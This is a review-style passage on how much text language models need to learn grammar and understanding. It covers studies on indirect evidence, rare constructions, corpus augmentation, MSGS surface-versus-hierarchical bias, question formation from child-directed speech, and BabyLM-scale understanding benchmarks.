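Yang and colleagues compare these results with older experiments on children. On binding, children's accuracy rises from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at about six. On questions out of a complex noun phrase, one of the island types, it rises from 55.3% at three to four to 92.5% at four to five, while a transformer trained on 100 million words scores 65.4%. The numbers are only loosely comparable, because the children acted out or produced sentences while the models chose between two. But this difference in tasks less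 easily explains why the children improved more steeply on much less language.

### Adding a bias to the learner

If the evidence is thin, the gap might close when the learner starts out with a useful preference. Yang and colleagues tried three such biases on the filtered 10-million-word corpus:

- **Practice with nested structure.** The model spends 2,000 training steps on an artificial language of matching brackets before it reads any English.
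- **Parse trees.** While it trains, the model learns to direct its attention to words that are close in the sentence's parse tree, which an existing parser supplies.
- **Limited memory.** The model starts with a strong preference for nearby words, which fades as training goes on. This imitates a child whose memory span is growing. The attention score of a word falls by r^t for each position of distance, where t is the epoch and r is 0.6. The penalty is 0.6 per position in the first epoch and only about 0.006 in the tenth.

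The parse trees gave the best scores on BLiMP and two other general grammar benchmarks, followed by the limited memory. On PoSH-Bench the differences were much smaller and less consistent. Parse trees helped with questions and binding but not with islands, while bracket practice combined with limited memory helped with islands. No single bias raised scores in all four groups. Yang and colleagues tested only one implementation of each bias, with one group of settings, so a different version might do better. But the result is evidence against the idea that these models lack only a general preference for hierarchical structure.

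### Learning a rare construction from common ones

Indirect evidence is easier to study when a construction is plausibly related to others. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studies the English pattern in *a beautiful five days*, where *a* goes with a plural noun and the adjective comes before the number. The pattern occurs 2,448 times in the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, in about 0.02% of utterances.

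Their test has 2,027 phrases that people rated as clearly acceptable and that do not appear in the corpus. A model is right only if it prefers the phrase to all four corrupted versions, which change the word order (*a five beautiful days*) or leave out the article, the adjective or the number. To keep common words from distorting the comparison, Misra and Mahowald scored each phrase C by

SLOR = (1/|C|) · log [ p(C | preceding words) / p_u(C) ]

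where |C| is the phrase's length in tokens, p is the model's probability and p_u is the probability that the phrase would have if each word occurred independently at its overall frequency.

Transformers trained on the full corpus got about 70% right. When Misra and Mahowald removed all 2,448 examples and retrained, accuracy fell to 47%. They put chance at 6.25%, which assumes the four comparisons are independent. Ranking the five versions at random would put the right one first 20% of the time, but 47% is well above that too. Models that count sequences of two or four words got 0%. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on vastly more text, got 83%.

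Misra and Mahowald replaced the examples with scrambled ones such as *ninety whopping a pages* to test whether the models would have learned any pattern equally well. Models trained on this version reached 43% on the real pattern, which they had never seen, compared with 37% on the scrambled one. Something else in English evidently helps models learn the real pattern.

Misra and Mahowald also looked for that support by removing related sentences. When training included no examples of the construction, the models' scores for it dropped substantially if the corpus also lacked phrases like *a few days* (55,373 in the corpus) or sentences like *six months is a long time*, which treat a plural measure as singular. Making numbers as common as adjectives after *a* or *an* had a similarly large effect. Removing phrases like *the usual forty dollars fine*, which share the construction's word order,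 had almost no effect. Removing an equally large random portion of the corpus lowered the scores much less, so the drops were not just due to having less text. Most of these effects were smaller when the models had seen the construction itself.

Models also generalised better when their 1,224 examples used many different adjectives and nouns than when the examples were repetitive. These results all concern one construction, which consists mainly of a fixed order of word types. Models that can learn it from indirect evidence can't necessarily learn question formation that way, which requires them to ignore the nearest auxiliary.

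### Finding the indirect evidence automatically

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences were relevant. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributes to a model's behaviour, to search a whole corpus without a hypothesis. For a corpus of N sentences, leaving out sentence i changes the model's loss on a set of test pairs by approximately

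(1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on sentence i, which describes how the sentence pushes on the model's parameters. The term q describes how the loss on the test pairs responds to changes in the parameters, and H measures how firmly the rest of the corpus holds the parameters in place. A sentence has a large influence if it pushes the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the loss on the test pairs. H is too large to compute exactly for a network of 67 million parameters, so Dai and colleagues approximated it. They also rescaled the result to keep sentences with unusually large gradients from dominating.

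In one study, researchers trained five transformers on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, they set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest (2.5% of the corpus) and retrained. For every phenomenon in all five models, accuracy on held-out pairs fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12.

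The influential sentences resembled the test pairs in structure, not just in vocabulary. They were a median of 4.7 times as likely as random sentences to partly meet the definition of direct evidence. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary did less harm than removing the influential ones. Removing the direct evidence for one phenomenon lowered the score on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on other phenomena by only 0.3.

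For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples hurt less than removing the indirect evidence. This fits the filtering results, since a model can do without many direct examples when thousands of similar sentences remain. The largest drops mostly came from phenomena that the models had barely learned, such as *ever* in questions, where accuracy started at only 31%. A big drop there reflects a shift in a weak or wrong preference more than the loss of a rule.

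Some kinds of indirect evidence do not work. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) taught models an invented word, *wug*, with training sentences that were identical to the test sentences, had the same structure but different words, or showed the same grammatical property through a different structure. Dai and colleagues cite the paper as an example of weak generalisation.

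### Adding the missing sentences

Renduchintala and Bhatia ran the reverse experiment on the nine BLiMP paradigms where their GPT-2, trained on 100 million tokens, scored below chance. For each paradigm, they had a larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, write documents in many genres that each contained a sentence of the required form. They then replaced 1% of the corpus with these documents and retrained. The replacement text came to a million tokens but included only about 3,000 sentences of the target kind. As a control, they replaced 1% with synthetic text that didn't target any construction. The table shows accuracy in percent, with an invented example of each kind of sentence.

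| Sentence of the kind added | No addition | 1% untargeted | 0.01% targeted | 0.1% targeted | 1% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guests who Ann knows have ever sung. | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| Every guest was there singing. | 23.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 |
| Ann knew what the man that met Tim fixed. | 23.8 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 |
| Has Tim ever sung? | 30.8 | 25.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
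| It's herself that Ann admires. | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| Who did Ann's visiting Tim annoy? | 40.4 | 31.3 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 52.2 |
| Tim has read which book? | 45.3 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 63.2 |
| Which book did Ann read and Tim buy? | 46.5 | 40.7 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| The women who met Tim hurt themselves. | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

Eight of the nine improved with the full dose, and Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that scarce data was the main obstacle for those eight. The evidence is strongest for the reflexive after *it's*, where a dose of 0.01%, or about 30 example sentences, raised accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%. With the full dose, the small model scored 78.9%, compared with 49.6% for Llama 3.

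For the others, the gains are less decisive than "eight of nine" suggests. Two of the eight are still below chance and two are barely above it. Renduchintala and Bhatia also publish every retrained model's scores on all 67 paradigms, and these vary widely even without targeted text. On the paradigm with *only* and *ever*, models that received other kinds of synthetic text scored from 17.0% to 45.4%. On questions out of a subject, they scored from 31.3% to 49.5%, so the targeted model's 52.2% is only slightly above that range. Repeated runs of each condition would show how much of the smaller gains is noise.

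The added documents follow the same templates as the test, so after reading *It's herself that Ann admires* a few times, a model may have learned only that a noun, not a verb, comes after *It's herself that*. That is enough to pass the paradigm, and it would explain why 30 examples help so much.

The paradigm that remained difficult, *The women who met Tim hurt themselves*, doesn't offer such a shortcut. The nearest noun, *Tim*, is the wrong antecedent, and the model has to connect *themselves* to *women* across a relative clause. This connection depends on c-command, on which the transformers in PoSH-Bench also scored close to chance. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that learning this paradigm may take many more examples or a stronger built-in bias, but they did not test doses above 1%.

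### Parasitic gaps

Lan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on constructions that are rarer and more complicated. Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy had argued that networks learn how English question words link to gaps, including the islands that block such links, and that this undermines the poverty of the stimulus argument there. Lan and colleagues replied with two cases where a second gap rescues a sentence that an island would otherwise rule out:

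- **Parasitic gap:** *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon* is grammatical, but *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon* is not.
- **Across-the-board movement:** *I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon* is grammatical, but adding *you* after *annoy* makes it ungrammatical.

Lan and colleagues tested seven models on thousands of such sentences, comparing the probabilities of *soon* and *you* after the shared beginning. Apart from GPT-3, no model gave the right word the higher probability in more than 18.1% of the parasitic-gap sentences or 30.1% of the across-the-board ones. GPT-3, whose corpus they put at 114 billion tokens, did so in 40.9% and 71.6%.

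A model could score badly just because *annoy* usually has an object, so Lan and colleagues also used a more lenient measure. It compares each sentence with a version that has *that* in place of *who*, where *you* is the right word. The model passes if its preference for *soon* over *you*, measured as log P(soon) − log P(you), is stronger after *who* than after *that*, even if it prefers *you* both times. Even by this measure, only GPT-3 and GPT-J, a model trained on about 400 billion tokens, did convincingly well.

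Lan and colleagues then added a few hundred simpler examples of the two constructions to a Wikipedia corpus of 90 million tokens and retrained a transformer on it.

| Construction | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | Prefers the right word | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Parasitic gaps | Lenient | 14.4 | 65.5 |
| Across-the-board movement | Prefers the right word | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Across-the-board movement | Lenient | 56.7 | 97.2 |

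The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences, so the network did not improve only by memorising examples. Lan and colleagues take the improvement as tentative support for the poverty of the stimulus argument, because the network could do better with richer text and so the original corpus was probably too poor. The result comes from a single training run, and on the stricter measure the retrained model still chose the wrong word in almost 95% of the parasitic-gap sentences. Part of the failure therefore comes from the network or from the small number of examples.

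Renduchintala and Bhatia interpret a similar result differently, as a sign that small models can learn grammar from 100 million tokens if the text has the right composition. The two interpretations are compatible, because an engineer can add sentences to a corpus, while a child has to learn from the language that people around them use. Whether children could learn the same way depends on whether the added sentences are more common in the training text than in ordinary speech, and none of these studies measured that for parasitic gaps.

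The evidence that scarcity is the cause is good for constructions that a short pattern can capture, but much weaker for question formation and c-command, which depend on the structure of the whole sentence. Restoring direct evidence at its natural rate did not improve question formation, yet GPT-2, trained on billions of tokens, reached 79%. For c-command, neither 3,000 added sentences nor GPT-2's corpus was enough. GPT-5.4 gets 99.4% of the PoSH-Bench c-command pairs right when asked which sentence is grammatical, so current models can learn the rule, though with far more text and training than any child receives.

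## Tests of whether a model prefers grammatical rules to surface patterns

Minimal pairs and probes test whether a model has learned a grammatical distinction, but not whether it relies on that distinction when a surface pattern fits its training examples equally well. For example, BERT's internal states contain a good deal of information about sentence structure, yet Warstadt and colleagues note that after fine-tuning on common language-understanding tasks, the model often relies on surface patterns instead.

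### Training on examples that fit two rules

To measure this preference, researchers fine-tune a model on sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical rule and a surface rule, then test it on sentences where the two rules give different labels. In 2020 Warstadt and colleagues did this with the twelve MiniBERTas and RoBERTa-base, using a set of tasks called MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set). One task pairs the rule "the main verb ends in *-ing*" with the rule "the sentence contains *the*". The invented sentences below follow its design.

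| Stage | Sentence | Main verb in *-ing* | Contains *the* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The cats who eat mice are purring. | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Some cats who are eating mice purr. | No | No |
| Test | Some cats who eat mice are purring. | Yes | No |
| Test | The cats who are eating mice purr. | No | Yes |

During training, the model learns to answer yes to sentences of the first kind and no to those of the second. Both rules give the right answer for every training example. Each sentence contains a verb in *-ing*, so a model that follows the grammatical rule has to identify the main verb. The test sentences also have different structures from the training sentences, so the model can't succeed by recognising a template.

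The score, called the linguistic bias score, is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and those of the grammatical rule:

(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct yes and no answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 1, one that always follows the surface rule scores −1, and one with no preference scores 0. If a model agrees with the grammatical rule on 40 of 50 yes sentences and 40 of 50 no sentences, it scores (1,600 − 100) / 2,500 = 0.6.

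MSGS has 20 such tasks, which pair four grammatical features with five surface ones. The other three grammatical features are an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, and the construction in *Sue is eager to sleep* rather than *Sue is likely to sleep*. The surface features are whether the sentence contains *the*, starts with *the*, has *the* before *a*, is longer than a certain length, or is in title case. Nine control tasks, in which only one feature predicts the label, test whether a model can detect each feature.

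### Detecting a feature and preferring it

Most models did nearly perfectly on the controls, including those trained on only a million words, except on the adjective and *eager to sleep* tasks, where models trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly. In the ambiguous tasks, all the MiniBERTas leaned towards the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion words, followed the grammatical rule with any regularity, though it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

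Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with sentences that fit only the grammatical rule. Models trained on more text needed fewer of these sentences to switch to that rule.

| Pretraining text | Share of clarifying examples at which the grammatical rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
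| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Already under way at 0% |

Ten sentences out of 10,000 training examples (0.1%) were enough to make RoBERTa-base use irregular verbs instead of title case, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred. Models trained on a million words had therefore learned to detect the form of the main verb, but those trained on a billion had not learned to prefer it.

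The exact size of this gap is uncertain. Models switch to preferring grammatical rules somewhere between the billion-word models and RoBERTa-base, but the training text for these models differs in source as well as amount. The gap also depends on which surface rule competes with the grammatical one. Most models ignored sentence length even without clarifying examples, but they strongly favored title case. MSGS measures which of two rules a model prefers when the training labels fit both equally well, so a model that answers by looking for *the* has made no mistake about English.

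### The BabyLM entries on the same test

The MiniBERTas may prefer surface rules because of their standard design. The tests in the 2023 BabyLM Challenge included six ambiguous MSGS tasks and five controls. *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023) compares the winning model, ELC-BERT, with the organisers' baselines and with LTG-BERT, the design that ELC-BERT modifies. The bias scores below are averages over the six ambiguous tasks.

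| Design | BLiMP, 10M words | BLiMP, 100M words | Bias, 10M words | Bias, 100M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 62.6 | 75.3 | −0.64 | −0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 69.5 | 75.1 | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | −0.68 | −0.57 |
| LTG-BERT | 80.6 | 85.8 | −0.43 | −0.42 |
| ELC-BERT | 80.5 | 85.3 | −0.45 | −0.26 |

Every average bias score is negative. With ten times as much text, LTG-BERT scored five points higher on BLiMP, but its bias score hardly changed. ELC-BERT's scores varied widely between fine-tuning runs. On the task with the main verb and *the*, its average was −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.88, so most runs ended up close to either the grammatical rule or the surface pattern.

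The competition's leaderboard looks much more favourable. Trained on 100 million words, ELC-BERT scored 0.47, ahead of RoBERTa-base at 0.24 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 0.26. Warstadt and colleagues describe each score as a mean over all the subtasks. This probably includes the five controls, where good models score near 1, so a model could have a positive mean and still prefer surface patterns on the ambiguous tasks. The Contextualizer model's 0.58 is stronger evidence of a preference for grammar, because even with a perfect score on all five controls, the model would need to average at least 0.23 on the other six subtasks. This is the best sign that 100 million words can be enough for such a preference, but it comes from a single uploaded set of predictions.

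### Questions after training on child-directed speech

Forming English yes-or-no questions by moving the first auxiliary can produce errors. Linguists call this rule linear because it depends on word order, and they call the rule of moving the main clause's auxiliary hierarchical because it depends on how phrases nest.

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and small transformers on 9.6 million words of speech to children from the CHILDES transcripts (less a tenth held back for testing). The models predicted this text better than a 5-gram model did, and most runs scored above 90% on most phenomena in Zorro, a set of minimal pairs similar to BLiMP. The researchers then gave them groups of six questions, made by copying the first or the main auxiliary to the front and deleting the first, the main one or neither. For *The girl who has met Tim did laugh*, the choices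 include:

- *Did the girl who has met Tim laugh?*, the correct question.
- *Did the girl who has met Tim did laugh?*, which picks the right auxiliary but forgets to delete it.
- *Has the girl who has met Tim laugh?*, which moves the first auxiliary and deletes the main one.

The third kind was the most frequent choice, and the correct question was the second rarest of the six. The first two kinds together made up 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers', compared with 33% for random choice. Children rarely make errors based on word order, and their mistakes are usually of the second kind.

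A second experiment trained models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from the transcripts, because a question can be judged correct only against its corresponding statement. On ordinary pairs, the models almost always got the first word of the question right. When the first auxiliary and the main one differed, their answers fitted the linear rule better than the hierarchical one. Training on the whole corpus beforehand helped the LSTMs a little and made the transformers worse. For some pairs of auxiliaries, the models put the same verb first wherever it stood in the statement, so part of what they learned was specific to particular words. Yedetore and colleagues conclude that a learner probably needs a stronger bias towards hierarchy, or information beyond the words, such as intonation or what the child can see.

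### How much text, and of which kind

In *How to Plant Trees in Language Models*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) got a more hopeful result with some of the same speech. They pretrained T5-type models, which learn to fill in missing stretches of text, and fine-tuned them on 100,000 artificial pairs of statements and questions that fitted both the grammatical rule and the linear rule. They then measured how often the models put the main auxiliary first when the subject contained a relative clause. A model that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

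| Pretraining text | Words needed to get most test questions right |
|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5 million |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 100 million |
| Web pages | 100 million |
| English Wikipedia | 1 billion |

The model trained on 5 million words of speech to children got 73% right, and the one trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia got 27%. Adding the children's speech to the Wikipedia text did not help. Simple language may work better because the same words recur in more contexts, or because more of its sentences are short and have a clear structure, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. The amounts are also rough, because a comparable model trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia got 46%, more than the one trained on 100 million, and Mueller and Linzen pretrained each model only once.

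In models pretrained on 34 billion words of web text, adding layers also improved the results, far more than widening them did. When Mueller and Linzen pretrained on speech to children instead, the score rose from 49% with two layers in each half of the network to 73% with eight. Depth may explain part of their disagreement with Yedetore and colleagues, whose transformers had four layers. The two studies also used different pretraining, and Mueller and Linzen's fine-tuning examples were artificial.

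A model may prefer hierarchical rules in one construction but not in another. When turning active sentences into passives, the model trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia picked the right noun to move 98% of the time, but it was right 27% of the time when forming questions.

### Training objective and training time

Some of the earlier evidence against transformers came from models with no pretraining. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported a strong preference for the linear rule in models that learned only to turn one sentence into another. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced this to the training objective. They trained small transformers from scratch on five artificial tasks with several objectives. Only language modelling, in which the model predicts every token of both the statement and the question, consistently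 led to the hierarchical rule. Models trained this way averaged about 75% on English questions, and some of the five runs reached 100%. An objective that counted only the question usually failed to produce the hierarchical rule.

The models learned the hierarchical rule well after they had mastered the ambiguous examples. Ahuja and colleagues examined a model partway through training, when it got 30% of the critical questions right. By switching off some of its attention heads (the units that combine information from other words), they found a part of the network that got 100% right. Switching off a different set left a part that got 0%. Both parts persisted to the end of training. When the researchers added 10,000 clarifying examples to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a part that followed the linear rule.

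Different training runs can produce models that follow different rules. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 79 transformers that had all mastered the ambiguous question examples, and found that one group followed the linear rule and another followed the hierarchical rule.

To explain why a model would favour hierarchy, Ahuja and colleagues compared four hand-written grammars for a simpler task, subject–verb agreement. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a grammar given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. Simpler grammars have higher priors. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum, and the grammar whose total is closest to zero is the most probable.

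| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit | Total | Total, 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases within phrases | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Word order only | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any word class may follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the phrase grammar scores best because the word-order grammar needs many more rules to cover the same sentences. With 12 types, the crudest grammar scores best. Transformers trained on the 120 types chose the correct main verb almost every time, while those trained on the 12 types did so about half the time. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation from two datasets, and it does not show that the networks contain such a grammar.

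This only partly answers Yedetore and colleagues. Their models already predicted every word, so the objective can't explain why they failed. The training text may have had too little variety, since sentences in speech to children average about five words. But in Mueller and Linzen's experiments, that kind of speech worked best. Yang and colleagues add that most positive results on question formation, including those from longer training, come from artificial data.

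### What this does to the figure of tens of millions of words

Ten to 100 million words are enough for a model to detect most of the grammatical features in these tests and to choose the right sentence in most minimal pairs. The amount a model needs to generalise by grammar when the evidence is ambiguous varies with the test and the training text. On MSGS, standard designs needed more than a billion words. On questions, the amount ranged from 5 million to a billion words depending on the text, and the models trained in conditions closest to a child's, on 8.6 million words of real speech with no artificial examples, failed.

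The poverty of the stimulus argument is about this kind of ambiguity. High BLiMP scores are therefore weaker evidence against it than they seem, because a model can score well and still extend a rule in a way that children almost never do. The results on child-directed speech and on training objectives are better evidence against an innate bias specific to language, since they suggest that a preference for grammatical rules can come from the text and from predicting it. But no model has yet learned to form questions reliably from the amount of natural speech a child hears, without artificial practice.

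## How language understanding improves with more text

Grammar tests mostly share one format and one aim. The tests that researchers call tests of language understanding have much less in common. They differ in what a model has to know, and also in whether it gets labelled examples to practise on first. The tests for the 2026 BabyLM round, as *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists them, are a fair sample:

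| What a model has to do | Tests | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether two sentences mean the same | MRPC, QQP | After fine-tuning |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | RTE, MNLI | After fine-tuning |
| Answer questions about a passage | BoolQ, MultiRC | After fine-tuning |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to | WSC | After fine-tuning |
| Know how the everyday world works | EWoK, Global PIQA | By comparing probabilities |
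| Know the properties of things | COMPS | By comparing probabilities |
| Keep track of objects as they move between boxes | Entity Tracking | By comparing probabilities |

Other studies test conversation, learning a task from examples in the prompt, and keeping track of what a character believes. Some of these abilities appear after about 100 million words and others only after hundreds of billions, so a single learning curve for "understanding" averages over skills that improve with different amounts of text.

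### Fine-tuned tasks and an early disagreement

The MiniBERTa curves for SuperGLUE were steepest beyond a billion words. Two slightly earlier experiments found that a small fraction of that amount was nearly enough for fine-tuned tasks.

In the larger one, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) trained Google's T5 model on shortened versions of a collection of web pages. Every model processed the same 34 billion tokens, so smaller corpora were repeated more times. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the translation score measures overlap with a human translation.

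| Corpus | Passes | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million tokens | 4,096 | 76.3 | 59.3 | 70.9 | 26.4 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.6 | 64.8 | 76.3 | 26.4 |
| 134 million | 256 | 82.6 | 70.0 | 79.8 | 27.0 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.9 | 72.0 | 81.0 | 26.8 |
| 34 billion | 1 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 80.9 | 27.0 |

Cutting the corpus to 537 million tokens, or about 400 million words, made almost no difference. With 134 million tokens, roughly the 100 million words of the larger BabyLM corpus, the model scored 0.7 points lower on GLUE and 1.4 points lower on SuperGLUE. Below that size, scores fell quickly. Raffel and colleagues suspected that the model had begun to memorise its corpus, because its error on the training text was much lower when the corpus was small. They expected this to affect larger networks more.

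The other experiment was in French. In *On the importance of pre-training data volume for compact language models*, Micheli, d'Hoffschmidt and Fleuret (2020) trained copies of a masked model with 17 million parameters on 10 megabytes to 4 gigabytes of web text, always for 200,000 updates. They then fine-tuned each copy on 50,741 questions whose answers are stretches of a Wikipedia passage, and scored how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. Without pretraining, the model scored 17.8. It scored 58.2 after pretraining on 10 megabytes and 68.5 after 100 megabytes, which is about 17 million words at six bytes a word. With larger corpora it scored between 69.4 and 71.0, with no clear trend as the corpus grew.

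That plateau could be due to the size of the network. Two larger French models of a similar design scored 88 and 92 on the same questions, so higher scores were possible, but a network with 17 million parameters may be too small to reach them with any amount of text. However, Micheli and colleagues also cite the developers of those larger models, who found no improvement on their evaluation tasks when they increased the corpus from 4 to 138 gigabytes. By the same conversion, 4 gigabytes is about 700 million words, so this result is also evidence against a need for billions of words.

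### Why the curves differ

Repeated passes over the same text probably explain part of the disagreement. T5's total training was fixed, so its scores show only the effect of less varied text. In the MiniBERTa comparison, training time varied too, because Zhang and colleagues searched over the number of updates and RoBERTa-base came from Meta's own, much longer run. Some of the steep rise at the top of their curve may therefore come from extra training.

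Labelled examples can also make up for missing pretraining text. The French model had over 50,000. Raffel and colleagues fine-tuned on all the SuperGLUE datasets together for about 262,000 updates, so a task with few examples could benefit from the others. Two of Zhang and colleagues' five tasks, COPA and CommitmentBank, have only a few hundred labelled examples each. Translation is the extreme case, because fine-tuning supplies many translated sentences. Pretraining T5 on the smallest corpus lowered its translation scores by only 0.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the language.

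The T5 experiments also make it more likely that RoBERTa-base gained from its different sources. Pretraining on Wikipedia alone gave a SuperGLUE score of 68.0. Adding a collection of e-books raised it to 73.2, above the 71.4 from a far larger web corpus. Nearly all of the advantage over the web corpus came from MultiRC, a reading test that draws heavily on fiction. The model pretrained on Wikipedia and e-books answered 50.9% of MultiRC questions completely correctly, compared with 25.8% for the model pretrained on the web corpus. MultiRC was not among Zhang and colleagues' five tasks, but the result shows how much a composite score can depend on whether the pretraining text resembles the test.

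A network of T5's size that reads 100 million words 256 times, and is then trained on many labelled examples, learns nearly as much as it would from 26 billion words. Fine-tuned tasks therefore don't strictly require billions of words.

These scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do. Models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE in early 2021, and the leading models of 2026 do so well on tests of this kind that the scores hardly separate them. Those models had far more text and a lot of training after pretraining, so their success is weak evidence of how much text is needed.

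### Fine-tuned tasks at BabyLM scale

The 2025 BabyLM entries could process at most a billion words, while T5 processed 34 billion tokens. They also had fewer labelled examples than T5, because the organisers cut these to at most 10,000 per task. The organisers had checked that existing models still ranked in the same order with fewer examples, but the cut may lower scores.

Charpentier and colleagues report that, under those conditions, the entries that matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP trailed both Llama and people on the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. The T5 results suggest that longer training and more labelled examples would close some of that gap.

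Learning curves at this scale also show understanding scores improving for longer than syntax scores. In *Data Efficient Pre-training for Language Models*, Paraskeva, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) trained causal models of 17, 58 and 91 million parameters from scratch on 2 to 160 million tokens, three times for each combination. The text came from either the BabyLM corpus or TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by ChatGPT. On TinyStories, BLiMP accuracy stopped improving at about 64 million tokens for every model size. GLUE scores levelled off at 64 million tokens for the smallest model, but kept improving at every step up to 160 million for the two larger ones. Training on the whole collection, which is well over twice 160 million tokens, substantially improved GLUE scores but did not significantly improve BLiMP accuracy.

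The average GLUE score rose only from roughly 64% to 70%, and results varied widely between tasks. With 160 million tokens of BabyLM text, the models got 86–88% on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same, and 85–87% on judging whether a film review is positive. On RTE, where guessing gives about 50%, they got 51–57%. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, they got about 34%, no better than chance. The MNLI score may reflect a fault in the fine-tuning, because the same models got around 80% on a related two-answer task, and Paraskeva and colleagues took their settings from earlier work on a 58-million-parameter model. GLUE also includes a test of grammatical acceptability, so it is not purely a measure of understanding.

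### Knowledge of the world

The gap is wider on tests without fine-tuning. EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) covers everyday physical and social relations. A model passes an item by giving a higher probability to the text that makes sense, and guessing scores 50%. The 2025 BabyLM entries scored roughly 50% to 54%, though their scores generally rose during training.

In the entity-tracking test, a passage describes objects going into and out of numbered boxes, and the model has to pick the right contents for one box from five options. Accuracy changes less regularly with more text on this test. For many of the models trained on 100 million words, it started high, fell, and then rose again. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats both tests as supplementary because their scores appear noisier than those on BLiMP.

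Language understanding depends on more than the amount of text. Charpentier and colleagues describe a submission by Necva Bölücü and Burcu Can that divided words into morphemes, their smallest meaningful parts, instead of the frequency-based pieces most models use. This improved scores by about 20% on EWoK and 40% on entity tracking.

These abilities do not improve together even with much larger corpora. In *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, about 750 times as much text as the larger BabyLM corpus. The table gives results for their billion-parameter model without fine-tuning.

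| Test | What it covers | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | 79.0 | 50.0 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 72.4 | 25.0 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| PIQA | Practical physical knowledge | 65.9 | 50.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 39.7 | 25.0 |
| OpenBookQA | Applying elementary science facts | 31.0 | 25.0 |
| RACE | Reading passages from school exams | 29.6 | 25.0 |
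| LogiQA | Logical reasoning about a passage | 24.4 | 25.0 |

After the same training, the model scores 47 points above chance on science questions but only at chance on logical reasoning. Its low scores on RACE and LogiQA show that grammar tests are a poor guide to reading and reasoning. A model with more parameters or fine-tuning might do better, so these scores don't establish that such tasks always need more than 100 billion tokens.

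To test whether language exercises help, Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced part of the raw training text with 14 kinds of exercise that a program can generate from any passage, such as correcting typos or restoring the order of shuffled sentences. The exercises improved the models' grammar but not their knowledge. BLiMP accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and the setting, while the average change on the other tests ranged from a gain of 0.15 points to a loss of 1.4. The largest loss came in the billion-parameter model when the exercises replaced repeated training on the same 42 billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues think the repetition had been helping the model retain facts.

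### Learning from examples in the prompt

Large models can often do a new task after reading a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge hoped to use it instead of fine-tuning, which takes a lot of computing time. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that it does not emerge robustly from the small amount of text the challenge allows, so entries are still fine-tuned on GLUE.

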